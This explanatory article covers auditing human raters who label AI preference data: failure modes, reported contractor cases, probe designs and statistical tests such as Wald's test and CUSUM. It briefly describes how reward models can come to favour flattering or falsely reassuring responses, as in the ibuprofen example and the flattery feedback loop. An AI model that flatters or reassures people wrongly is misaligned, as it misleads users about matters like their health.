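# Auditing the human raters who supply AI preference labels for drift and adversarial behaviour

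## What are preference labels, and how can the people who give them go wrong?

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini learn first from large quantities of text and later from human judgement. Companies pay raters, also called annotators, labellers or contractors, to read two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is best. Each of these judgements is a preference label. Auditing raters means checking, while they are still working, whether their labels can be trusted. This is hard because raters can fail in several ways and change over time, and because many of their judgements can't be checked against a known correct answer.

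### From a comparison to a trained system

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with tablets for high blood pressure. Response A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these tablets, harm the kidneys. It suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B is shorter and warmer and says there is no problem. A rater reads both and picks A. The resulting label consists of the prompt, both responses, and a mark in favour of A.

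Real tasks look much like this. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, instructs raters to read the conversation, decide which of two models answered better, and justify the choice, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily rate and critique ChatGPT's replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. They summarise what the user wanted and then score several versions of the reply from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. When two replies to the same prompt get different scores, those scores imply a pairwise label.

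A single label carries little information, so developers gather a great many. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, speak of millions, pooled from public and private sources. The developer then typically uses the labels to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number: the higher the number, the more the raters should like the response. The usual link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

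P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses to that prompt, and the sigmoid function turns the difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. A difference of zero gives 50%, one gives 73% and two gives 88%.

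Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each label pushes the gap between the two responses' scores in the direction of the rater's choice, with a force equal to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice. A wrong label therefore pushes hardest where the model was confidently right. For example, if the model scores A two points above B, a label for A pushes with a force of 0.12, while a label for B pushes the other way with a force of 0.88.

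The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. Either way, the language model picks up the raters' habits. If most raters had chosen B in the ibuprofen case, training would have favoured cheerful reassurance over a correct warning.

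### Skill, diligence and intent

Suppose the label says B when A is right. The rater may have read both responses carefully but, knowing nothing about drug interactions, found B more convincing. That is a failure of skill, meaning how accurately a rater judges when trying. Or the rater may be a pharmacist who clicked B at the end of a long evening without reading either response. The pharmacist has the skill but lacks diligence, meaning effort on the item at hand. A third possibility is that the rater read both responses, saw that A was right, and chose B to spoil the training. This rater has both skill and diligence, and the fault is in intent, meaning whether the rater wants the labels to be right, wants them to be wrong, or doesn't care.

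A wrong label looks the same in the dataset whether the rater lacked knowledge, was tired or chose it as sabotage, but the sensible response differs. A rater without medical knowledge may do good work on travel questions, and a tired one may need a break or better pay. A saboteur has to be removed, and their earlier labels need to be rechecked.

The mathematical models in this field mostly describe diligence. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater treats each comparison either carefully or not at all. A careful label follows the preference of the wider population, so that if a share p of people would prefer A, the rater picks A with probability p. A careless label is a coin flip. If the rater is careful on a fraction η of items, then

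P(label says A) = η × p + (1 − η) × ½

Suppose 90% of people prefer A on a question, and a rater answers carefully half the time and guesses at random the other half. The rater picks A with probability 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. A rater who is always careful also picks A with probability 0.70 on a question where 70% of people prefer A. Partly careless work on a clear question can therefore produce the same frequencies as careful work on a disputed one.

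*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives a second version, which multiplies the gap r(A) − r(B) in the Bradley-Terry formula by a commitment parameter between 0 and 1. A rater at 1 follows the formula, and a rater at 0 chooses at random. Neither version has a separate variable for skill, so an auditor who estimates a low value cannot tell whether the rater lacks knowledge or effort. Neither can represent sabotage, because a rater who favours the worse response would need a commitment parameter below 0, which is not permitted.

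Some raters label poorly from the start, while others begin well and get worse. Suppose careful raters choose the expected response in 90% of comparisons. A rater who does this for 800 comparisons and then chooses at random for the next 200 averages 82%, the same as a rater who worked at 82% throughout. For the first rater, the auditor should keep the initial 800 labels and discard the rest, which requires knowing when the change happened. An entrance test would not catch this rater, who would have passed it honestly.

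Drift is any change over time in how a rater labels comparable items. It can be sudden, as when a diligent rater becomes careless, which is called a lapse, or it can be slow. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells a slow case, which a worker under the pseudonym Carol described to New Scientist. She began by using a chatbot to check her work for breaches of the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income. After that, it became easier to put everything through the chatbot. Many of her projects involved writing scenarios rather than comparing responses, but raters who compare responses could drift in the same way.

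Labels can also shift because the guidelines change, even if the rater doesn't. A Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. A rater who follows a new rule about emojis will label old comparisons differently, and an auditor who looks only at the labels may mistake this for a decline in the rater's work. Working conditions can change too. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) recounts interviews with more than 30 platform workers, nearly all of whom described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer lost a project that paid $21 an hour and days later saw the same work offered under another name at $16. Such treatment probably makes some raters less careful, although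 the interviews did not measure this.

### Documented cases

Scale AI's work for Google is a well-known example of poor rating work on a large scale. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore relays a 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc., which obtained internal Scale documents and spoke to former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale ran a programme called Bulba Experts, meant for experts in their fields. Contributors flooded it with "spam", the documents' term for gibberish, incorrect information and chatbot-generated reasoning. Many were still paid. Some of those Scale caught returned by using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A former queue manager said that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for, and remembered 800 spammers arriving in one team.

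Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before it reached customers. Scale was disputing how much bad work reached Google, and hardly disputed that contractors submitted it. The documents mostly describe written material, so the case is only indirect evidence about preference labels. Still, the contractors worked through Outlier, which also runs comparison tasks, and its sister platform Remotasks.

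A newer case involves raters of ChatGPT's responses. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of the three said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. This is a failure of diligence, but the coin-flip model fits it badly because a chatbot's choices are far from random. A rater who copies them may look steady and competent, even though the developer isn't getting the human judgement it is paying for.

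Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who has trained models for various AI companies and admitted to either ignoring the results and choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. By this account, the same rater was sometimes careless and sometimes committed sabotage. In the longer quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating results. This single anonymous account doesn't show how common such conduct is, but if the contractor was telling the truth, adversarial intent among raters is more than a theoretical assumption.

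### Why checking the labels is not enough

Preference labels can't always be marked right or wrong. A pharmacist might be able to mark the labels for the ibuprofen question. But if the user had asked for a toast for a brother's wedding, and one response was funny and the other tender, careful raters would disagree without any of them being wrong. Liu and colleagues treat this as the main difference between preference labelling and older tasks such as image classification, where a picture of a cat has a correct label.

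The same difficulty weakens comparison with an expert, which Liu and colleagues describe as the main method of quality control today. If 60% of people prefer the funny toast, two careful people drawn at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while someone flipping a coin will agree with either of them 50% of the time. On such a question, whether a rater agrees with the expert is almost no evidence of whether the rater was trying. On a question that splits people 90 to 10, careful people agree 82% of the time, so the comparison becomes informative.

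The auditor also can't judge a rater by how the trained model turns out. *How Humans Help LLMs* explains that the model's performance is an aggregate, delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's effort. Developers evaluate a model on dozens of metrics and train it on a mixture of many raters' work. The paper on golden questions adds that this mixture includes labels from AI. A rater who contributes 2,000 labels to a set of one million accounts for 0.2% of it. Even if the model is visibly worse than expected, the developer has no practical way to trace the fault to that rater.

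Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found noise in more than 20% of preference labels in many datasets. This gives a rough idea of the total problem, but the figure isn't broken down by cause, which is what an auditor would most want to know.

### What companies disclose about their checks

The more detailed accounts of rater checking at OpenAI come from leaks. Cox obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. These reviewers must not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable, or use AI themselves. They look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion, and judge the overall pattern. They don't tell suspected raters their reasons, since raters who know the signs can avoid them. Scale's supervisors on the Google project, by contrast, were advised to use ZeroGPT, a detection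 tool.

Companies' public statements give less detail. After Cox's first article, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website stating that humans may review content to improve model performance. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Mercor, which supplies raters for work on ChatGPT, said that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes anyone it confirms to have used AI. According to Infobae, a lawsuit in Texas alleges that Mercor also monitors workers' screens with a program called Insightful. None of the companies' statements specifies what share of the work the company checks, how often the checks miss bad raters or accuse good ones, or how long it takes to notice a change. Mercor's statement also does not specify what happens to the labels that removed raters have already delivered.

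Liu, Cai and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, describe ordinary practice in 2025 as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by experts. This is a judgement by people close to the industry, not a survey finding, but it is consistent with the leaks and statements.

### The probe and its price

An auditor who cannot verify every label can still test the rater with probes. A probe is any item or check that the auditor inserts into a rater's work to measure the rater rather than to obtain a label. It may be a comparison whose answer the auditor already knows, or one that the rater has seen before. The rater's response is evidence about the labels they gave shortly before and after the probe.

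Gathering that evidence costs money, and the amount depends on the rater's pay. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour to doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae. If a comparison takes ten minutes, a single probe, which yields no new label, costs up to $30 with the doctor and up to $1.25 with the Tagalog rater. An auditor who turns every tenth comparison into a probe would spend up to $1,800 on testing for every 100 hours the doctor works. Probing less often saves money, but the auditor then takes more labels on trust and a lapse can go unnoticed for longer.

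## What can serve as a test item when a preference has no right answer?

A test item is worth including only if careful and careless raters tend to answer it differently, and on a matter of taste like the wedding toast they often don't. Auditors can instead use comparisons that almost everybody judges alike, or they can do without a right answer and compare the rater's choice with another person's or with the rater's own earlier one.

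### The kinds of probe

A gold question is a comparison whose answer the auditor knows, or treats as known. The ibuprofen question could be used as one. A rater can answer wrongly from a lack of skill or a lack of diligence, so gold questions measure the two together. They do so only on comparisons clear enough to have a known answer.

An instructed item contains a command, such as "select the first option", somewhere in its text. Following the command takes no knowledge or taste, so a failure is fairly clean evidence that the rater didn't read that line. A pass shows little more than that the rater read it, since they may still have ignored both responses. The command also reveals that the item is a test.

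A self-consistency check shows the rater a comparison they have already judged. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings, and showing the repeat in a different session where possible, so that the rater can't answer from memory. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. A rater who always clicks the left-hand response will pass a plain repeat, but will contradict their first answer every time if the auditor swaps the two responses. Swapping doesn't catch habits that follow the content, such as always choosing the longer response.

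In expert re-labelling, an expert judges a sample of the comparisons a rater has already finished, and the auditor counts how often their choices match. The rater sees no sign of the check, but the developer must pay for the expert's time, and a rater whose taste differs from the expert's will score lower. An auditor can also count matches with other raters, which costs little extra when several people already label each comparison. However, a mismatch may be the other rater's fault, and raters will also agree closely if they all paste their work into the same chatbot.

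The table shows the percentage of probes that four hypothetical raters would pass if 99% of careful people chose the expected answer to a gold question, a careful rater repeated an earlier choice 95% of the time, and the expert checked questions on which careful people, including experts, split 90 to 10. The auditor randomises which side the expected answer appears on.

| Rater | Gold question | Instructed item | Repeat | Repeat with order swapped | Match with expert |
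|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 82 |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always picks the left | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Reads carefully, then picks the worse response | 1 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 18 |

Gold questions do best on these numbers, and they would be enough if every comparison had a clear right answer. Repeats can't expose the saboteur in the last row, who is as consistent as the careful rater, but unlike gold questions they work on comparisons where nobody can say which answer is right.

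### Estimating diligence from agreement

To turn a pass rate into an estimate of diligence, an auditor needs a model of the rater. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues use the coin-flip model, where η is again the fraction of items that the rater judges carefully and p the share of people who prefer A. Suppose an expert, judging independently, picks A with probability q. The two agree when both pick A or both pick B, and adding up those two chances gives

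P(rater and expert agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

Averaged over many comparisons, a rater's pass rate, meaning how often they agree with the expert, is (1 + c̄η)/2. Here η is the share of the time the rater is careful rather than guessing, and c̄ is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the shares of the public and of experts who prefer the first response. c̄ determines how much a change in diligence affects the pass rate. On questions that split both the public and experts 90 to 10, c̄ is 0.64, so a rater who is careful half the time agrees with the expert 66% of the time and a fully careful one 82%. On questions that split both groups 60 to 40, c̄ is 0.04, and the same two raters agree with the expert 51% and 52% of the time. If the expert tends to prefer the response that most people reject, c̄ is negative, and careful raters agree with the expert less often than raters who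 choose at random.

For repeats, Liu and colleagues add a quantity δ, which allows for the fact that even careful people sometimes change their minds. A careful rater gives the same answer twice with probability 1 − δ/2, and a careless one with probability ½. Together,

P(same answer twice) = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η) × ½ = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

This has the same form as the expert formula, with 1 − δ in place of c̄. Liu and colleagues show that the error in estimating η has a floor, proportional to 1/(c̄√n) for n expert checks and to 1/((1 − δ)√n) for n repeats. For the same n, self-consistency therefore has the lower floor whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. If 1 − δ is 0.9 and c̄ is 0.3, an expert would have to check nine times as many items to reach the same floor.

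Liu and colleagues estimated how evenly people would split on the pairs in four preference datasets. On three of them, even an ideal expert check needed between 100 and 500 items per rater to be reasonably reliable. Repeats did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the PKU dataset, where most pairs were close calls. But they chose the values of δ for these calculations rather than measuring them by having people label comparisons twice. The advantage of repeats is therefore a result about their model, which took only some of its inputs from preference data.

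The choice of δ matters because a careful rater who likes both wedding toasts may well choose differently next week. On 60–40 questions, repeats would still be more informative than expert checks unless δ were above 0.96, which would make careful raters almost random. The greater danger is that an auditor who assumes the wrong δ will misread the result. Suppose a fully careful rater has a δ of 0.4 on a set of close calls, and so gives the same answer 80% of the time. An auditor who assumes a δ of 0.02, as Liu and colleagues do in one of their simulations, would conclude that this rater is careful only 61% of the time.

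The formula for repeats also relies on a rater being either careful both times or careless both times, which seems unlikely if the two showings are days apart. If whether a rater is careful at one showing is independent of whether they are careful at the other, the pass rate becomes ½ + η²(1 − δ)/2. With δ at 0.1, a rater who is careful half the time would repeat 61% of their answers, compared with 73% under the original formula. An auditor who used the original formula on that 61% would estimate the rater's diligence at 0.25, half its true value.

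Repeats also protect careful raters whose tastes differ from the majority's. These formulas don't capture that advantage because they model each careful label as a fresh draw from the population, whereas real people have stable tastes. Suppose 80 of 100 raters always prefer brief answers and 20 always prefer detailed ones. On pairs that differ only in length, a careful rater from the smaller group agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random answers, but agrees with their own earlier answers every time. An auditor who relied on agreement with colleagues instead of repeats would remove this rater.

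The same tolerance lets through raters who have misunderstood the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative when others take it to mean emotionally supportive. Such a rater can be perfectly consistent while measuring something the developer didn't ask for. Repeated items can't reveal this, so the auditor would have to ask raters how they understand the instructions or look for groups of raters who answer certain items differently.

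### Using a reward model to find gold questions

Having experts write gold questions is slow. Liu and colleagues propose a four-step method for picking what they call golden questions from the comparisons that a developer already wants labelled. They say the answer should be nearly certain and the item should look like the rest of the work.

1. Score both responses with an existing reward model, and use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference into P, the estimated probability that people prefer A.
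2. Compute the certainty |P − ½|, which is 0 for a toss-up and approaches ½ when the reward model strongly favours one response.
3. Rank all the comparisons by certainty and keep those at the top as candidates. The expected answer is the response with the higher score.
4. Have human experts go through the candidates and choose the final set.

For example, a score difference of 0.5 gives a P of 0.62 and a certainty of 0.12, so the pair would stay in the ordinary work. A difference of 5 gives a P of 0.993 and a certainty of 0.493, which makes the pair a candidate test item. Liu and colleagues also show a pair that the method should avoid, from a dataset called HelpSteer. Its two answers to the question "What is the history of the bed?" are similar short histories, both running from simple platforms to adjustable beds, so an auditor can't judge a rater's effort from which one they pick.

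To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues compared the choices of a public Skywork reward model with the recorded labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the two agreed on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Agreement was lower on the most certain half and lowest across all pairs. Two smaller reward models gave similar results.

Not all of these labels are human judgements of preference. In UltraFeedback, one of the six datasets, GPT-4 rated the responses. In another, PKU-SafeRLHF, Liu and colleagues kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response and counted the safe one as preferred, which is closer to a factual judgement than a matter of taste. An agreement rate of 90% would also be too low for a strict test. If careful raters disagreed with one expected answer in ten, only 35% of them would get all ten gold questions right. The few items at the top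 of the ranking are probably clearer than the top tenth as a whole, but they still need the experts' review in step four.

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues then tried the method on people. They recruited 90 raters through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to do short tasks, and asked each to pick the safer response in nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the nine were probes, and raters who passed both earned a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 raters the probes were gold questions, which a reward model trained on the dataset had scored at more than 99.99% certainty. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response.

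The researchers used accuracy on the other seven pairs to measure the quality of ordinary work, and compared raters who passed both probes with those who failed at least one.

| Type of probe | Accuracy of raters who passed | Accuracy of raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated better and worse raters more sharply than the instructed items did, as Liu and colleagues had predicted, but only by 4.1 points. With seven ordinary pairs per rater, one more correct answer is worth 14 points. The gap between better and worse raters was therefore less than one pair with either kind of test, and the advantage of gold questions was less than a third of a pair. With 45 raters in each arm, some of whom failed, a difference that small could easily be luck.

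The instructed items may also have had an unfair disadvantage. One pair answered a question about using social media to make an ex-partner feel bad. Response 1 advised against it, Response 2 gave tips, and the added sentence told raters to select Response 2. But the general instructions had asked for the safer response, so a careful rater could have failed this item by following them. That would make the careful and careless groups harder to tell apart.

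Raters who failed a gold question still got 81% of the ordinary pairs right, well above the 50% expected from guessing. If raters always answered correctly when they were careful and guessed otherwise, 81% would mean they were careful on about 62% of items. The experiment therefore supports treating gold questions as a weak signal of how well people do on other work. An auditor who took one failure as proof of random clicking would be wrong about most of these people.

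### What easy questions leave out

The seven ordinary pairs in the Prolific experiment were also easy. Liu and colleagues chose only pairs on which a reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 90%, so that they could mark the raters' work. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it meant the experiment compared performance on very easy items with performance on fairly easy ones. Whether success on gold questions predicts careful work on subtle comparisons remains untested.

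There is good reason to doubt that a rater who passes gold questions is also careful on close comparisons. The pairs with the most certain answers are those where one response is glaringly better, which a rater can often see from the first line. A rater who skims might catch 98% of glaring differences and guess on subtle ones. They would pass two such gold questions 96% of the time, yet their labels on close comparisons would be worthless. The coin-flip model rules this case out by assuming that a rater is equally likely to be careful on every item. In practice, people probably save effort where a comparison takes the most reading. Gold questions need certain answers and should resemble the ordinary work, but choosing the most certain pairs makes them unlike that work.

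Subtle gold questions are possible, but selecting pairs that a reward model is certain about won't find them. An expert could take a sound medical answer and change one dose. Most people would need to read closely to notice, and the correct choice would still be beyond dispute. But writing questions by hand is expensive, and a failure could again mean that the rater lacks medical knowledge rather than diligence.

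When a reward model supplies the expected answers to gold questions, raters pass by agreeing with the earlier raters whose labels trained it. Suppose those earlier raters liked flattery, and the model now gives a flattering response a very high probability of beating a blunt one. A new rater who dislikes flattery will fail that gold question however carefully they read. If the auditor removes enough of these raters, the developer loses judgements it paid for that would have corrected the old model. The next reward model will then be trained on labels from the remaining raters, who like flattery, and will give flattering responses an even higher probability of winning.

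The experts' review can break this circle if they discard any question where a sensible person could defend the other answer. It helps less if they only confirm that they would have chosen the same response, particularly if they share the earlier raters' taste. Raters who copy their answers from a chatbot could also pass these gold questions more reliably than honest raters do, because chatbots trained on similar preferences will probably favour the same responses as the reward model.

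### When careful people contradict themselves

Repeated items don't depend on the reward model's preferences, but they assume that a careful rater has a stable opinion to repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues question this assumption with evidence from surveys. Since the 1960s, researchers have found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers to the same question months apart can be almost unrelated. Psychologists have also found that people form many preferences on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind. A rater may therefore contradict themselves without being careless.

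Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies, and in PluriHarms, 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were. The researchers chose these datasets because raters in more widely used ones rarely see the same output twice. Both use a 100-point scale instead of a choice between two responses, so the findings apply to preference labels only by analogy.

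Their basic measure is a gap of at least 15 points between the scores one rater gave to two similar items. They found such gaps in 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%). Both figures probably overstate the instability. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, and a rater may have had good reason to score different responses differently. The PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other.

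The narrower comparisons are more convincing. In three of the PluriHarms pairs, the two requests meant the same thing in different words, and 17% of the 281 paired scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

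Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong. They attributed 25 to raters having no real opinion, 14 to raters forming one on the spot, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. The sorting depended heavily on content. They put all 18 cases involving a greeting in the "no opinion" group because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But a bored rater who drags the slider anywhere would produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. That makes pure carelessness less likely, although people can pass one and then stop trying.

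Auditors should choose carefully which items to repeat. A changed answer about a greeting is weak evidence against a rater. The ibuprofen question is a much better test, because a careful reader has a definite reason to choose the same answer again.

### Does filtering remove noise or a minority?

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. This sounds like a test of what would happen if an auditor removed everyone who failed self-consistency checks. The filter, however, didn't use repeated items at all. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the theme labels on which all three agreed. For each rater who had scored at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

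inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of the rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all their work. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it can also be a sign of discernment. Suppose a privacy theme includes one question about the degrees that bank executives hold and another about the personal details of schoolchildren. A rater who scores them 5 and 90 makes a sensible distinction, but it raises their ratio and makes them look less consistent than a rater who gives both 90.

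The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and across raters, inconsistency correlated with the average harm score at −0.65. Because the 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues present the full 13 points as the effect of filtering in their abstract.

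The 18.6% figure may overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. In the detailed account, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and compared their majority verdicts with those of panels drawn from all raters. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Seventeen prompts would be 18.6% of about 91, while the combined 28 would be 18.6% of about 150. If the figure combines the two counts, removing the less consistent half reversed about 11% of verdicts. Some of those reversals would happen with any random half of the raters, since a small change in the panel can change the verdict when opinion is evenly divided.

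It is therefore hard to say whether the filter removed noise or people with a different view. Some raters contradicted themselves on the reworded reactor prompts in ways that no coherent view of harm could explain. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, education, income, political leaning and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter did not single out an obvious social group. But it did single out people who saw less harm. They may have been careless, or they may have been more tolerant and more inclined to judge each prompt separately. The data fit both explanations because there is no standard for how harmful the prompts really were. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on such measures improves a reward model.

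Self-consistency checks with true repeats carry less of this risk, because a rater with a firm minority view passes them. But they are biased against undecided people. If an auditor removes everyone who wavers on a contested question, the remaining labels will come from people with firm opinions, and the reward model will learn that the question is more settled than it is. Comparing each rater's consistency with other people's on the same items would reduce this bias. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving inconsistent raters' labels less weight instead of discarding them, which would also help.

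An auditor can also check which way the suspected raters lean before removing any of them. On comparisons they judged twice, careless raters should often disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. If the suspected raters mostly chose the same side both times, they probably share an opinion, and removing them would change what the developer's model learns to favour.

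## How many test items does it take to judge a rater or notice a change?

A careful rater sometimes fails a probe and a careless one often passes by luck, so an auditor has to combine several results before judging a rater. The number needed depends mainly on the gap between good and poor raters' pass rates and on how often the auditor can tolerate being wrong. Statisticians developed most of the methods for factory inspection, decades before anyone collected preference labels. The formulas require only the probability of passing each probe, so they also apply to raters, but the simulations behind them use generic numerical data.

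### A fixed batch of probes

The simplest test gives every rater the same number of probes, n, and counts the correct answers. If a rater's true accuracy is p, the share they get right will typically miss p by the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rater who is right on 90% of test items, the standard error of measured accuracy is 9.5 percentage points with 10 items and 6.7 with 20. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items, and reducing it to 3 points takes 100. A rater who passes 9 items out of 10 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 60% and 98% (a 95% confidence interval). Passing 18 out of 20 narrows that range only to between 70% and 97%.

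An auditor who only wants to separate good raters from poor ones needs less precision. Suppose a good rater is right on 90% of probes and a poor one on 60%. With 10 probes and a pass mark of 8, the auditor would fail 7% of good raters and pass 17% of poor ones. With 20 probes and a pass mark of 16, those errors fall to 4% and 5%, which may be acceptable. But a rater who is right on 80% of probes would pass the 20-probe test 63% of the time.

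Every probe also takes the place of a useful label. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* examines this trade-off for workers who estimate quantities such as prices and probabilities. When each worker can answer only a limited number of questions, adding control questions measures the worker better but leaves fewer answers to the questions of interest. For a rater who stays for only 100 comparisons, a 20-probe test would take up a fifth of them.

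### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A fixed batch wastes probes on obvious cases. If a rater gets the first five wrong, the auditor learns little from the next fifteen. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each probe, the auditor adds a score to a running total. The score is the logarithm of how much more likely that answer would be from a good rater than from a poor one:

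- correct answer: ln(0.9/0.6) = +0.405
- wrong answer: ln(0.1/0.4) = −1.386

A wrong answer moves the total more than three times as far as a correct one, because good raters rarely give wrong answers, but even poor raters often give correct ones.

If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of error each way, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.94. The auditor clears the rater when the total reaches +2.94 and treats them as poor when it reaches −2.94. Eight correct answers in a row bring the total to +3.24, which is past the upper limit, and three wrong answers with two correct ones bring it to −3.35, which is past the lower limit.

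By Wald's identity, the average number of probes equals the average final total divided by the average score per probe (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*). A good rater gains an average of 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 1.386 = 0.226 per probe, and a poor one loses 0.311. Since 5% of tests end at the wrong limit, the average final total is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 in the right direction. Clearing a good rater therefore takes about 2.65/0.226 = 12 probes, and exposing a poor one takes about 2.65/0.311 = 9.

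This is an approximation because it assumes the total stops exactly on the limit, when one wrong answer can carry it well past. Counting every possible sequence of answers gives averages of about 13 and 11 probes, but the errors are also smaller than planned. The test wrongly flags about 3% of good raters and passes about 4% of poor ones. It still needs only a little over half as many probes as the fixed batch of 20.

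The test needs many more probes when good and poor raters are more alike. If a poor rater is right on 80% of probes instead of 60%, it takes about 72 probes to clear a good rater and about 60 to expose a poor one. This narrower gap may be closer to practice. In the Prolific experiment, raters who passed two gold questions were right on 92% of the other pairs, compared with 81% for raters who failed. The test also has to classify every rater as good or poor, even when neither description fits. With the original scores, a rater who is right on 77% of probes has an average score of zero, and the test is nearly as likely to clear them as to reject them.

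*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) adapts Wald's test to decide which crowd worker to ask for the next label and when an item has enough labels. An auditor instead uses the test to judge the worker.

### Noticing a change

Wald's test assumes that the rater is either good or poor throughout, so it can be slow to detect a lapse after a long good record. After 100 probes at 90% accuracy, a rater's total averages 22.6. If their accuracy then falls to 60%, it takes about 73 more probes just to bring the total back to zero. Restarting the test every month avoids this delay, but the risk of a false accusation accumulates. If a good rater faces a 5% risk each month, they have a 46% chance of being falsely accused at least once in a year.

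The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, deals with this by refusing to give credit for good work in the past. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. The auditor reverses the signs, so that the total W measures evidence of a decline, and never lets W fall below zero:

new W = max(0, old W + score), where the score is +1.386 for a wrong answer and −0.405 for a correct one

W stays near zero while the rater works well, though it jumps whenever they make a mistake. If the rater lapses, W tends to climb, and the auditor raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91, five wrong answers in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

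A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. A false alarm is one raised before any change has happened, and the delay is the number of probes, or of labels, between a change and the alarm. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) gives the standard results for both. A threshold of ln(1/α) keeps the false alarm rate at or below α, so with a threshold of ln 1000, a rater who never changes will go at least 1,000 probes between false alarms on average. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average amount that W gains per probe after the change.

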